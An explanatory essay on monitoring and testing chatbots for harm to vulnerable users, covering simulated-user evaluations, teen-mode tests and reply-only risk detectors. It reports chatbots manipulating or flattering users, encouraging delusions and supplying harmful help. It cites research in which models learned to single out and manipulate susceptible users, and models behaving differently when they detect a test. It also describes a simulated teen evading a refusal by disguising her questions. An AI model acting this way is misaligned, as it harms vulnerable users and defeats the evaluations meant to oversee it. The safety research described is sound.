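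The tweets were public and followers could already see them, as the charity pointed out, but friends skim tweets and mostly forget them. Radar picked out people's worst moments and sent them to followers who might be friends, strangers or bullies. Critics warned that an abuser could use the alerts to learn when a victim was weakest, and some users said they would stop tweeting about their mental health. Samaritans suspended the app after nine days and later closed it for good. In terms of the five acts, people objected to the inference rather than the reading, because Radar made it about a named person without their knowledge and any follower could act on it.

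Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people by text message, uses software to estimate which texters are in most danger and moves them up the queue. This is profiling by the GDPR's definition, and about as sensitive as profiling gets, but it serves the purpose for which people text. The charity instead drew an outcry for sharing anonymised conversations with Loris, a for-profit company it had founded, which used them to develop customer service software. Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, and the charity ended it within days.

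A rule against profiling might not have applied to Crisis Text Line's sharing of data with Loris, because Loris didn't need to infer anything about any texter. Crisis Text Line said that users had agreed to its terms and that it had removed identifying details. But someone texting a helpline in a crisis isn't considering whether their messages should be used to develop software, and Zaman and Garimella's results give reason to doubt how much removing those details protects people.

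The norms for chatbots are less settled than those for helplines. Some users treat a chatbot like a counsellor, others treat it like a search engine, and the company that runs it may see it as something else. Contextual integrity still gives clear answers in extreme cases. A user who writes about self-harm can reasonably expect a concerned question in reply, but not an advertisement for sleeping pills. The framework is less useful for deciding whether to alert a 16-year-old's parents, because family norms conflict with counselling norms.

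### Does an unstored inference harm anyone?

Many people will find these worries exaggerated. They would say that software that detects a crisis, offers a helpline number and keeps no record leaves nobody worse off, even if the law may call the momentary inference profiling. Similarly, a lifeguard watches every swimmer for signs of trouble, and nobody feels profiled. The American judge Richard Posner defended a general version of this view in the Washington Post in 2005, arguing that a machine can't invade anyone's privacy merely by collecting and processing data.

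Error is the easiest problem to address on this view, because a false inference that nobody stores can't be used against a user later. It can still do immediate harm if it leads to a police visit. Also, if a monitor repeatedly misreads one group of users, as Llama misread women who asked technical questions, nobody can discover the pattern from inferences that weren't stored.

Discarding the inference does little to protect users against later demands for data if the company keeps the conversation, because anyone who obtains the text can draw the inference again, perhaps with a better model. The chatbot's reply may also preserve the inference, since a helpline number in the transcript shows what the system concluded.

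A court can also prevent a company from keeping a promise to delete the text. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge hearing the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. That duty ended in September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified conversations from users who had done nothing to involve themselves in the dispute.

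The concern that monitoring may deter people from seeking help is harder still to answer, because it depends on what people believe about the system. A user who suspects that a chatbot will report them may stay silent even if it deletes everything immediately. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance, although reading the articles was legal. This is only a hint, because Wikipedia readers aren't people in crisis, who, like those who avoid helplines, may fear being sent to hospital more than having a record kept.

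A momentary inference is therefore close to harmless when the response is mild, the conversation is deleted too, and users have good reason to believe that both are true. Secrecy makes it harder to give users that reason. Radar sent its conclusions to other people without telling the writer, whereas a chatbot that asks "Are you thinking of hurting yourself?" checks its inference with the one person who can correct it. The user can answer that the line is from a short story, or that they meant it.

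## Testing chatbots with invented users

These worries about inference don't arise when the user is invented. An evaluator who wants to know how a chatbot treats a suicidal 13-year-old can make one up and decide what has happened to her. The evaluator then knows her age and state of mind without needing any real child's data. A tester or a language model can write the messages of this *simulated user*.

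Inventing the users also avoids the low base rate that causes a monitor to raise so many false flags. An evaluator can write every test user as suicidal, so every conversation tests how the chatbot handles a crisis. The evaluator learns how often the chatbot fails with that kind of user, but not how many such users there are or which real ones need help now.

### How a test is built

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRROR-Eval, a test of how chatbots respond to people in a suicidal crisis. Most of the team work at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

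The tests start with six *personas*, profiles that set out a user's age, history, troubles and way of talking: a girl of 13, a boy of 17, a man of 19, a woman of 26, a man of 42 and a widow of 68. Their troubles are based partly on a Singaporean study that reconstructed the lives of people who had died by suicide. Each persona appears in two scenarios. In "ideation" the person thinks about death but has no specific plan, and in "planning" they have a method, the means or a time in mind.

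Google's Gemma 3 language model then played each persona for 20 turns, responding to the chatbot's messages. The team tested the public products rather than the bare models, so the results include the effects of each company's instructions and filters. They kept ten conversations for every combination of persona, scenario and chatbot, 960 in all.

An LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, labelled every turn. It rated how serious the user's risk was and judged whether the chatbot's reply recognised it. It also looked for nine harmful behaviours, or "red flags", and seven protective ones. The red flags include supplying methods, glorifying suicide, shaming the user and taking the place of human company.

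The last step is a human check, which was limited here. Six experts mostly agreed with the label definitions, but they didn't check whether GPT-5.4 had applied them correctly to the conversations.

### What MIRROR-Eval found

The team tested four general chatbots and two companion apps, Replika and Character.AI (as three different characters). The table gives the share of conversations with at least five red flags.

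| Chatbot | Five or more red flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but the gap between GPT-5.5 (20 of 120 conversations) and Claude Sonnet 5 (12 of 120) could easily be. Nearly half of the conversations with each of these two models still contained at least one red flag.

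A chatbot could recognise a crisis and still handle it badly. The judge found that Grok recognised the user's risk in 85% of conversations, yet nearly as many contained five or more red flags. The companion apps often listened without judging, but at the ideation stage they pointed the user to crisis help in only 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots. A test that measured only whether the chatbot noticed the danger would have missed most of these failures.

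The chatbots' behaviour also changed with the stage of the crisis. When the user had a plan, the share of GPT-5.5's conversations with five or more red flags fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Liao and colleagues warn that the judge may score conversations more strictly when they contain explicit talk of suicide. That could explain part of Grok's rise, but not GPT-5.5's fall.

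There are other reasons to be careful with the numbers. Among the companion apps, the red flag that increased most at the planning stage was "substituting professional care", from 2.0 to 5.8 per conversation. Its definition was one of the two that the experts liked least, with two of the six disagreeing (the team later revised the rubric). A count of red flags also gives every kind the same weight. Most of GPT-5.5's red flags at the ideation stage were for taking the place of human company and none were for supplying methods, which is much less alarming than the total suggests. An OpenAI model was also grading an OpenAI product, although Claude's slightly better score is some evidence against favouritism.

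At the ideation stage, the general chatbots averaged 6.2 red flags with the 13-year-old girl and 2.8 with the 19-year-old man. This doesn't establish that they treat young girls worse, because the two personas differ in age, sex, family troubles and writing style, and any of these could have caused the gap.

### Changing one thing at a time

To find out what her age contributes, an evaluator has to change her age and nothing else. This is a *paired test*. Suppose an evaluator asks a chatbot for a month of meals at 1,000 calories a day, 400 times, each time in a new conversation. Half of the messages begin "I'm 43" and the other half "I'm 13". A judge who sees only the replies marks whether each one contains the diet. Say that 160 of the 200 replies to the 43-year-old do, and 30 of the 200 replies to the 13-year-old. (These numbers are invented.) Then:

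effect of the cue = rate with "I'm 13" − rate with "I'm 43" = 15% − 80% = −65 percentage points

The two messages differ by one character, so nothing else about the user can explain the gap. Chatbots can answer the same message differently, so the evaluator has to send each one many times. With 200 replies to each message, the margin of error is about 7 points either way.

The gap between the rates shows that the chatbot takes a stated age into account, but 15% of the children who gave their age would still get the diet.

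The comparison message should contain a sentence similar to the cue, because adding any sentence can change a reply. To test "I stopped my medication", an evaluator could pair it with "I stopped my piano lessons" and follow both with the same request for help investing the user's savings in a new company. The judge would mark whether the chatbot endorses the plan without raising any doubts. A careful chatbot should do this less often after the sentence about medication. If it did so more often, it would be more sycophantic with people like the man in mania.

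Paired tests need many replies when the harm is rare. An evaluator needs about 2,300 replies on each side to have an 80% chance of telling a 2% rate of harmful replies from a 1% rate. Longer conversations are also harder to compare, because the simulated user responds to what the chatbot says and the two conversations soon diverge. The evaluator can fix the user's messages in advance, which makes them less natural, or accept that the measured difference reflects both the cue and the changes it caused later in the conversation.

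A bigger limitation is that "I'm 13" tests only how the chatbot responds when a child states her age. The hard case is a child who asks for a diet without mentioning her age. An evaluator can try weaker cues, such as a maths test tomorrow or a mother who checks her lunchbox, to find out how faint the hint can be before the chatbot provides the diet. With no hint, the two messages are identical, so the comparison can't test anything.

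Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's safety online, ran something close to a paired test in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) of Claude. Its testers showed signs of suicidal thinking and then asked about harmful substances, and Claude refused and gave crisis resources. When they asked again in a new chat, Claude answered. The assessment gives examples rather than rates, so it isn't clear how often this happens.

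It isn't obvious what Claude should have done in the second chat. A nurse with the same question deserves an answer, and nothing in the new conversation suggested a crisis. The testers found that Claude's memory, even when switched on, had gaps on safety topics. To keep refusing, Claude would have to carry the disclosure over from the first chat, which means keeping a record of it.

### Harm that an average hides

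Paired tests matter more if a chatbot treats susceptible people differently from everyone else. Marcus Williams and colleagues showed how this can happen in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models to win approval from simulated users, in settings such as a therapy chat, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest.

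An average score would barely reflect manipulation that affects only a small group of users. If a model manipulates every susceptible user and nobody else, and those users account for 2% of test conversations, it behaves well in the other 98%, which most people would call a very good score.

The experiment used models that are small by today's standards, and the researchers invented the susceptible users, so it shows what training on approval can produce rather than what any company's chatbot does. Within months, though, a similar problem appeared in a commercial chatbot. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, and it later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. That sycophancy was easy to notice because it affected so many users, whereas a chatbot that flattered only people in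 mania might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

The remedy is to report results separately for each kind of simulated user and to include pairs of users who differ only in how susceptible they are. But the evaluator still has to guess which weaknesses to test. If every simulated user is lonely, the test would miss a model that had learned to exploit grief.

### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections it applies to accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, had been testing ChatGPT with teenage accounts since July, so it could repeat the same prompts after the launch. Its October report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, draws on more than 4,000 prompts and rates ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

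ChatGPT refused all romantic and sexual roleplay, and clinicians judged much of what it wrote in a crisis to be sound. The main complaint was missing referrals. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a particular kind of professional or a general medical service. ChatGPT provided one for 77% of those prompts before the teen mode launched and 74% after, so most of this failure predates the teen mode.

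The kind of help changed more. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Hotline mentions fell from 63% to 3% in replies about depression but rose from 4% to 58% in replies about drugs and alcohol. This before-and-after comparison resembles a paired test, but the testers acknowledge that OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model in the meantime.

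OpenAI disputes the findings. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), the company says its own, larger data show that under-18s saw hotline resources more often during the study period. Both sides could be right, because displays can increase when more teenagers are in distress or when ChatGPT offers help to those who don't need it. The testers found some unneeded offers too, as ChatGPT suggested a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which the clinicians thought needed one.

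The sharpest dispute is about alerts to parents. OpenAI says it sends them when its systems detect that a linked teenager may be in serious danger. The testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account and played four teenagers. Amara, 14, wanted a plan to end her life. Priya, 13, cut herself, and when ChatGPT wouldn't help, she disguised her questions as a school project and then as cooking. Vivian, 17, was starving herself, and Elise, 16, was making herself vomit. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were all explicit about the harm, but no parent account received an alert.

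OpenAI replied that the controls take about three hours to start working after accounts are linked. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the bulk of their testing" may have finished before the controls were active. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but it doesn't say how many were in each group. Fowler, who works with the testers, writes in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026) that they also saw failures "well beyond that window". ABC News notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, though its review was still critical.

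If even a few accounts were past the three hours, the missing alerts are a real failure. The testers' explanation for them is less certain. They concluded that alerts depend on accumulated history rather than on how serious a message is, because the four alerts they received in their wider testing were all on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. But those accounts had also been through hundreds of crisis prompts, which gave the system many more chances to send an alert. They were also paid accounts, while the new accounts were free.

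A paired test could settle this. A tester could link two accounts of the same type, wait a day, and spend several weeks asking for homework help on one and talking about self-harm on the other. The tester would then have the same conversation about suicide on both. If only the second account produced an alert, the system would need a history of a teenager's distress before it could protect her, and her parents would be least likely to hear about her first cry for help.

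The testers compared accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old and found no meaningful difference in language, complexity or topics. So knowing a user's exact age seems to make little difference to what ChatGPT writes, at least within the teen mode.

### How the format changes the score

The results Anthropic published in December 2025 are old but still instructive, because the company put the same models through several kinds of test. The figures are the share of responses on suicide and self-harm that were appropriate.

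| Model | Single message, clear risk | Many turns | Continuing a real conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The three models perform almost identically on single messages, but Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in only about half of the longer conversations. Single-message tests alone would have made it look nearly as safe as its successor. The columns differ in scenarios as well as conversation length, so the drop from 98.6% to 86% isn't purely the effect of more turns.

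In the last column, the models continued a conversation between a real user and an older Claude model as if they had written the earlier replies. Language models tend to stay consistent with what they have written, so this tests whether a model can recover after a conversation has gone wrong.

The same technique gave a very different result for sycophancy. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of the conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Yet when one Claude model played the user from the beginning and another graded the result, all three scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. Anthropic thinks there is a trade-off with warmth, since it had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, sometimes more than users might like. The 10% figure is probably more relevant to someone whose delusions have been building for weeks, because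 the conversation will have gone wrong long before they are in danger.

Later scores are hard to compare with these. *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a score of 94% on many-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6. It attributes the improvement to updated graders, so it is unclear how much the chatbot itself improved, or whether Opus 4.6 was really worse than Opus 4.5, which scored 86%.

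In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become somewhat worse at responding to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. It said it had largely fixed this by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation on Anthropic's own site. Companies that build their own chatbots on the same model write their own instructions, so their users may not get the fix. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticizes Anthropic for disclosing the decline quietly, under a reassuring headline, and finds similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, describes that model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5.

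### How realistic the users are

Simulated users are simpler than real ones. In MIRROR-Eval's pilot runs, most conversations had stopped developing after about 15 turns, whereas Adam Raine used ChatGPT for months. A persona who is planning suicide is written to reveal the plan, while many real people hide their suicidal thoughts. Evaluators can write users who hide things, such as Priya, but only with disguises they have thought of. A high score is therefore less informative than a low one. A chatbot that fails an invented girl who says plainly that she wants to die will probably fail some real girls too, but one that helps her may still miss a real girl who hides the same wish by saying she's just tired.

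The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Anthropic looks for this by examining a model's internal activity during automated audits, in which one model takes another through troubling scenarios. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that such awareness appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. These audits cover far more than vulnerable users. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect is, or whether it makes the model behave better or worse. If it makes the model more careful, test scores will overstate how well the model behaves with real users.

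Real conversations should be harder for a model to recognise as tests, and they contain the rambling and concealment that invented ones lack. Anthropic already uses them in tests where a model continues a conversation from partway through. It gets these conversations, without names, from users who pressed the feedback button, some of whom had written about wanting to die.

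## Judging the chatbot's replies alone

Anthropic can replay those conversations because the users chose to send them in. A monitor for everyone's conversations would have to process things that people never chose to share, but it could examine only what the chatbot writes. If a chatbot tells a lonely man that it loves him and begs him not to go, the fault is in the reply, so a monitor can find it without working out whether he is lonely.

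Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) develop this idea in detail in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*. They argue that a monitor can't measure psychological harm directly, because the harm depends on the user and may build up over many conversations. They look instead for *risk factors*, observable chatbot behaviours that could plausibly lead to such harm. A risk factor isn't proof of harm, but the company controls how its chatbot behaves and can correct risky behaviour without knowing which users have been hurt.

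### Eight risk factors

The team chose behaviours that they could define narrowly and recognise in a single reply.

| Risk factor | Counts | Doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming consciousness | "I want to keep existing" | Summarising a debate about machine consciousness |
| Claiming human experience | A memory from "when I was a kid" | A story clearly presented as an illustration |
| Claiming a physical body | "my hand is on your back" | Describing the hardware the model runs on |
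| Claiming emotions | "I miss you" | "I'm happy to help" |
| Reinforcing attachment | Asking the user to stay because the chatbot would be lonely | Offering to continue another time |
| Encouraging users to replace people | Saying the user is better off talking to the chatbot than to friends | Saying a chatbot can add to other support |
| Promising unconditional agreement | "I will always back you up" | Supporting one particular decision |
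| Encouraging privacy violations | Explaining how to record a partner secretly | Helping a parent monitor a device with the child's knowledge |

Akpinar and colleagues don't claim the list is complete, and it covers manipulation much better than sycophancy or dangerous advice. None of the eight factors applies when a chatbot tells a man he is a prophet, because it hasn't promised to agree with him in future. They also don't apply when a chatbot recommends a crash diet to a 13-year-old. A company would need other detectors for both kinds of reply.

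### A cheap filter and an expensive judge

Labelled examples of these behaviours are scarce, so the team made their own. For each factor, a language model wrote 700 single messages and 300 longer scenarios designed to provoke the behaviour, and the team tried them on chatbots from several companies. This produced 47,062 usable replies. An LLM judge, usually OpenAI's GPT-5.4, checked each reply three times for each of the eight factors, and the majority vote became the label. Only 2.7% of the 373,873 labels were positive.

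The judge based its labels on the reply, but it could use earlier messages, including the user's, to settle exceptions, such as whether a child knew about a parent's monitoring.

One human annotator then labelled 2,959 of the same combinations, and the judge's labels matched the annotator's in 92.4% of cases. Because there was only one annotator, these labels can't show how often people would disagree with each other about the definitions.

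Running an LLM judge on every reply would be expensive, so the team trained a much cheaper classifier to go first. Software converts each reply into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, and the classifier combines them into a probability for each factor:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂))

The x's are the reply's numbers, and the classifier learns b and the w's from the labelled replies. The classifier is called linear because it adds up weighted numbers before turning the total into a probability. A more complex neural network did no better.

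In a *cascade*, the classifier passes likely cases to the judge, and the system flags a case only if the judge agrees. The team set the classifier's threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of true cases in a development set, and used the judge to filter out the false alarms. They then tested each system on replies that the human annotator had labelled and the classifier had not seen.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Judge calls saved |
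|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 100% |
| LLM judge | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0% |
| Cascade | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 73% |

The test set had only about 190 replies, and some factors appeared in very few of them, so the small differences in F1 mean little. The cascade's clearest advantage is that it needs fewer judge calls. All the systems did worst on claims of emotion, with F1 scores between 0.53 and 0.58. Precision would probably be lower in ordinary use, where these behaviours are rarer than in a test set built around them.

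### DelusionEval and the people behind it

The team also tried their detectors on real conversations, including some with people who say a chatbot harmed them. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) had collected the chat logs of 19 such people, many of whom came from a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o. All 19 people showed signs of delusional thinking. One came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

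*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on logs from 18 of these people. It uses 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, in which the original chatbot had shown one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. The model under test receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. The test then restores the original reply before moving on to the user's next message, so the model never continues from its own earlier replies. An LLM judge scores each new reply.

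In the stretches of conversation chosen for delusional behaviour, 86% of the original replies showed it. When GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4 answered the same messages, the figures were 50% and 16%. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, and it did better the second time partly because the researchers had picked out bad replies, which a second attempt will usually improve on. The original chatbots may also have had instructions or memories that the test lacks. Comparing GPT-4o's 50% with GPT-5.4's 16% is therefore the fairer measure of progress.

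Longer conversation histories made some behaviours worse. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, rising to 41.1% with 350 earlier messages added to the conversation.

That last failure can't be detected from replies alone. Failing to discourage self-harm is a failure only if the user has brought it up, so DelusionEval's judge also reads the preceding messages. Microsoft's eight factors don't have this problem because they are all things a chatbot does. A monitor that reads only replies will usually miss a chatbot's failure to write something it should have.

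### What the detectors found in real conversations

Akpinar and colleagues first tested their detectors on 177 replies that Moore's team had published as labelled examples. In a human check of the flags, the cascade's precision was 96.6%, compared with 88.4% for the judge alone and 65.6% for the linear classifier. The cascade also flagged 14.9% of a larger set of 6,237 replies from DelusionEval, which was too many to check by hand.

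The next test used Replika conversations that *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) collected from Reddit screenshots. The cascade's precision fell to about 76% and the linear classifier's to 38%, though both estimates are rough because they come from a sample of 100 flags. A classifier trained on invented conversations is evidently less precise on unfamiliar ones, but the judge removes many of its false flags.

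As a sample of ordinary traffic, the team took 10,066 replies from WildChat, a large collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Checking every reply for all eight factors would have required 80,528 judgements, but the filter passed on only about 2,300, a reduction of 97.1%. In one flagged reply, the chatbot claimed that it "used to have a Roblox account". Nobody has measured the precision of the flags on WildChat, so the share that would be false alarms in ordinary use is unknown.

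The flag rates on WildChat also seem to contain an error. Akpinar and colleagues report that the cascade flagged 1.5% of replies and the judge alone flagged 0.4%. Since the cascade flags a reply only when the judge also flags it, the cascade should never flag more replies than the judge. The judge's votes vary a little between runs, but that could hardly explain the difference between about 40 replies flagged by the judge alone and about 150 flagged by the cascade.

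The 1.5% figure is more suspicious. The cascade didn't flag any single factor in more than 0.2% of replies, so the total could reach 1.5% only if nearly all eight factors were close to 0.2% and almost never appeared together. In DelusionEval, they often appeared together. Akpinar and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, which matters to anyone planning to use the system because it would flag 4 million of every billion replies at the lower rate and 15 million at the higher one.

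### Flags come in clusters

A single flag means little, since a chatbot may write "I miss you" once and never again. The team therefore looked at whether flags recur within a conversation, using 705 conversations from DelusionEval. Their measure is *lift*:

lift = chance of a flag in the reply after a flagged one ÷ chance of a flag in any reply

The lift would be 1 if flags were scattered at random, but it ranged from about 3.6 for claims of emotion to 7.3 for reinforcing attachment. (The team left out privacy violations because they were too rare to measure.) If a chatbot reinforced attachment in 2% of all its replies, a lift of 7.3 would mean it did so in nearly 15% of the replies immediately after one that reinforced attachment. Different factors also tended to appear in the same reply, with lifts of 3.6 to 15.3.

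The lift doesn't establish that one bad reply leads to the next. Suppose a fifth of conversations have flags in 20% of their replies, scattered at random, and the rest have none. The overall rate is then 4%, but the chance of another flag right after a flagged reply is 20%, which gives a lift of 5 even though no flag made the next one more likely. Some users ask their chatbot to play a romantic partner and others ask it about tax, and this difference alone would produce clusters.

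The clusters are useful for monitoring, whatever their cause. A conversation with twelve flags deserves more attention than twelve conversations with one flag each, and a company can find it without deciding whether the user is ill.

### Reading the probabilities behind the words

A different kind of detector looks at words the chatbot considered as well as the ones it wrote. A language model writes by giving every possible next piece of text a probability and then picking one. GAUGE, which Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, designed for chatbots that talk to children, reads these probabilities for a fixed list of emotional words. It works in three steps:

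1. At each point in a reply, GAUGE records the logarithm of the probability of every word on the list, and then averages these over the whole reply. The result is a list of numbers, **z**.
2. From dialogues that people have labelled as safe or harmful, it learns a second list, **λ**, that represents the typical pattern of a harmful reply.
3. It scores a new reply by how closely the two patterns align: score = (**λ** · **z**) ÷ (|**λ**| |**z**|), which runs from −1 to 1.

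This method adds only 2 to 3% to the model's response time, because the model has to compute the probabilities anyway. However, outside evaluators often can't use it because they need access to those probabilities.

GAUGE's results are modest. On a standard set of dialogues, its area under the curve was 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. Its F1 was 0.64, barely above the 0.63 of HateBERT, an older classifier of hateful language whose area under the curve was 0.51, almost exactly chance. A detector that flagged every reply would also get an F1 of 0.63 if 46% of the dialogues were harmful, roughly the share that the study's other scores imply.

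GAUGE appears to do much better on child safety. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) contains 299 questions that a child might ask and a chatbot for children should refuse, such as whether one can recharge a phone in a microwave. GAUGE missed 18 of them, or 6%, while Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 291. But MinorBench contains no harmless questions, and Park and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for harmless questions. A detector that flagged everything a child typed would have missed none of the 299, so the 6% doesn't show that GAUGE can tell dangerous questions from harmless ones.

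It is also debatable whether GAUGE avoids examining the user. The model's probabilities depend on the whole conversation so far, so a user who writes about despair will probably make words of despair more likely in the reply, even if the reply is a good one.

### Diets

The evidence is mixed on whether a monitor can detect harm by reading only the chatbot's replies. Diet advice is a hard case because its danger depends on the reader.

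In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) put 97 questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders to three freely available models. An LLM judge that saw both question and reply graded the replies on seven kinds of risk. A clinician graded a sample of the replies without seeing the questions. The judge and clinician's agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.77 overall and 0.79 for diet and health advice. It was lower for helping users hide their symptoms (0.62) and for stereotyped ideas about who gets eating disorders (0.54), where the problem often lay in the question.

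In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had an LLM judge rate the safety of advice about health and money on a seven-point scale. The judge typically gave the advice a 5 ("safe") when it had no information about the user, but a 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it was given the profile of a highly vulnerable user. The researchers didn't formally check the judge's scores against human ratings, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

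The two results are consistent because the replies were graded with different readers in mind. Wang's grading rules required the clinician to consider the effect on a vulnerable user, whereas Kempermann's judge considered an average one. A monitor that reads only replies can therefore catch a dangerous diet, provided it evaluates each reply as if the reader might have anorexia.

A monitor based on that assumption would raise many false alarms. *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on requests for food advice. A clinician on the team judged about 30% of two models' answers to be unsafe even when the request was neutral, such as what to eat today. The team also counted terms for calories, restriction and "healthy" foods, which can feed intrusive thoughts about eating, and found some in nearly every reply that gave advice. A monitor that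 flagged such words would flag almost all diet advice, most of it to people who came to no harm.

Those flags could still help a company improve its standard advice, for instance by not volunteering calorie targets, but they wouldn't identify the conversations in which a target did harm.

### Comfort

A good reply to someone in distress can look much like a harmful one. Park and colleagues concede that GAUGE might give "I understand why you feel hopeless" a high risk score because it contains words of despair. Yet Moore and colleagues point out in their study of the chat logs that acknowledging painful feelings can help a suicidal person. The chatbots in those logs did so after about two thirds of suicidal messages. Penalising such replies would push a company towards colder chatbots.

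Microsoft's definitions work well for some of these cases. Under them, "Stay, I get lonely without you" is attachment reinforcement, but "Stay and talk to me until your sister gets there" isn't, because it asks the user to stay for the user's sake. Claims of emotion are harder to classify, because "I'm sad to hear that" could be either a claim to have feelings or ordinary politeness. The detectors' low scores on this factor suggest that they often fail to distinguish the two.

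### Role-play

Many users of companion apps write stories with the chatbot, and a sentence that would be alarming if meant seriously may be harmless in a story. Ren and colleagues give an example in which a man drags the user's character away screaming and Replika's character then slips out unnoticed. They labelled it harmless, but some LLM judges called it physical aggression. Across 20 judges, the share of harmless conversations wrongly flagged ranged from 3% to 90%.

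Microsoft's judge may have the same problem. It flagged 26.7% of the Replika replies for claiming a physical body, and 77% of those contained actions between asterisks, the usual way to write stage directions in such chats. The linear classifier flagged far fewer, perhaps only because the team had kept role-play out of its training data.

A monitor can't simply ignore role-play, because it can do harm too. In DelusionEval, one model often excused its behaviour as fiction in its written reasoning. By this reasoning, it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but the user's love made it alive within the story, which the user may not have seen as fiction.

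Sewell Setzer's conversations with Character.AI were also role-play. Park and colleagues quote an exchange in which he asked what the character would say if he came home right now, which they take to mean suicide. The character replied, "please do, my sweet king". The reply is terrible only because of what he had said. Read alone, it is a tender line from a romance, and none of Microsoft's eight factors clearly applies to it.

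A monitor that reads both sides of a conversation can still misjudge it. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that reads the conversation as well as the latest reply. It detected manipulation better than every other system they tried, but its F1 was only 0.46. Ren's 20 judges also saw both sides, and none reached 80% precision on manipulation.

### What a reply gives away

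A monitor that reads only the chatbot's replies still receives a good deal of information about the user, because chatbots repeat what people tell them. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, 36.3% of the chatbots' messages summarised something the user had just written. If a user confesses to self-harm, the reply may well begin "It sounds as though you hurt yourself again last night". That sentence is health data about the user under the reasoning of the EU's Court of Justice, even though a machine wrote it.

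Judging only the chatbot's replies protects privacy mainly by limiting what the monitor infers and keeps. "This reply claims to have feelings" is a judgement about the chatbot, and a company can store it without storing the reply. Akpinar and colleagues recommend encrypting the results, limiting who can see them and deleting them once they have served their purpose. They also warn against using flags to judge particular users.

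Judging the chatbot's replies alone is harder when the concern is a cluster of replies. To notice that a chatbot has reinforced one person's attachment forty times since March, a company has to keep a count on that person's account. The count technically describes the chatbot, but anyone who obtained it would guess that the user was lonely or in love. A company could instead count flags within each conversation and delete the total when the conversation ends, but it would then miss dependence that builds up over months.

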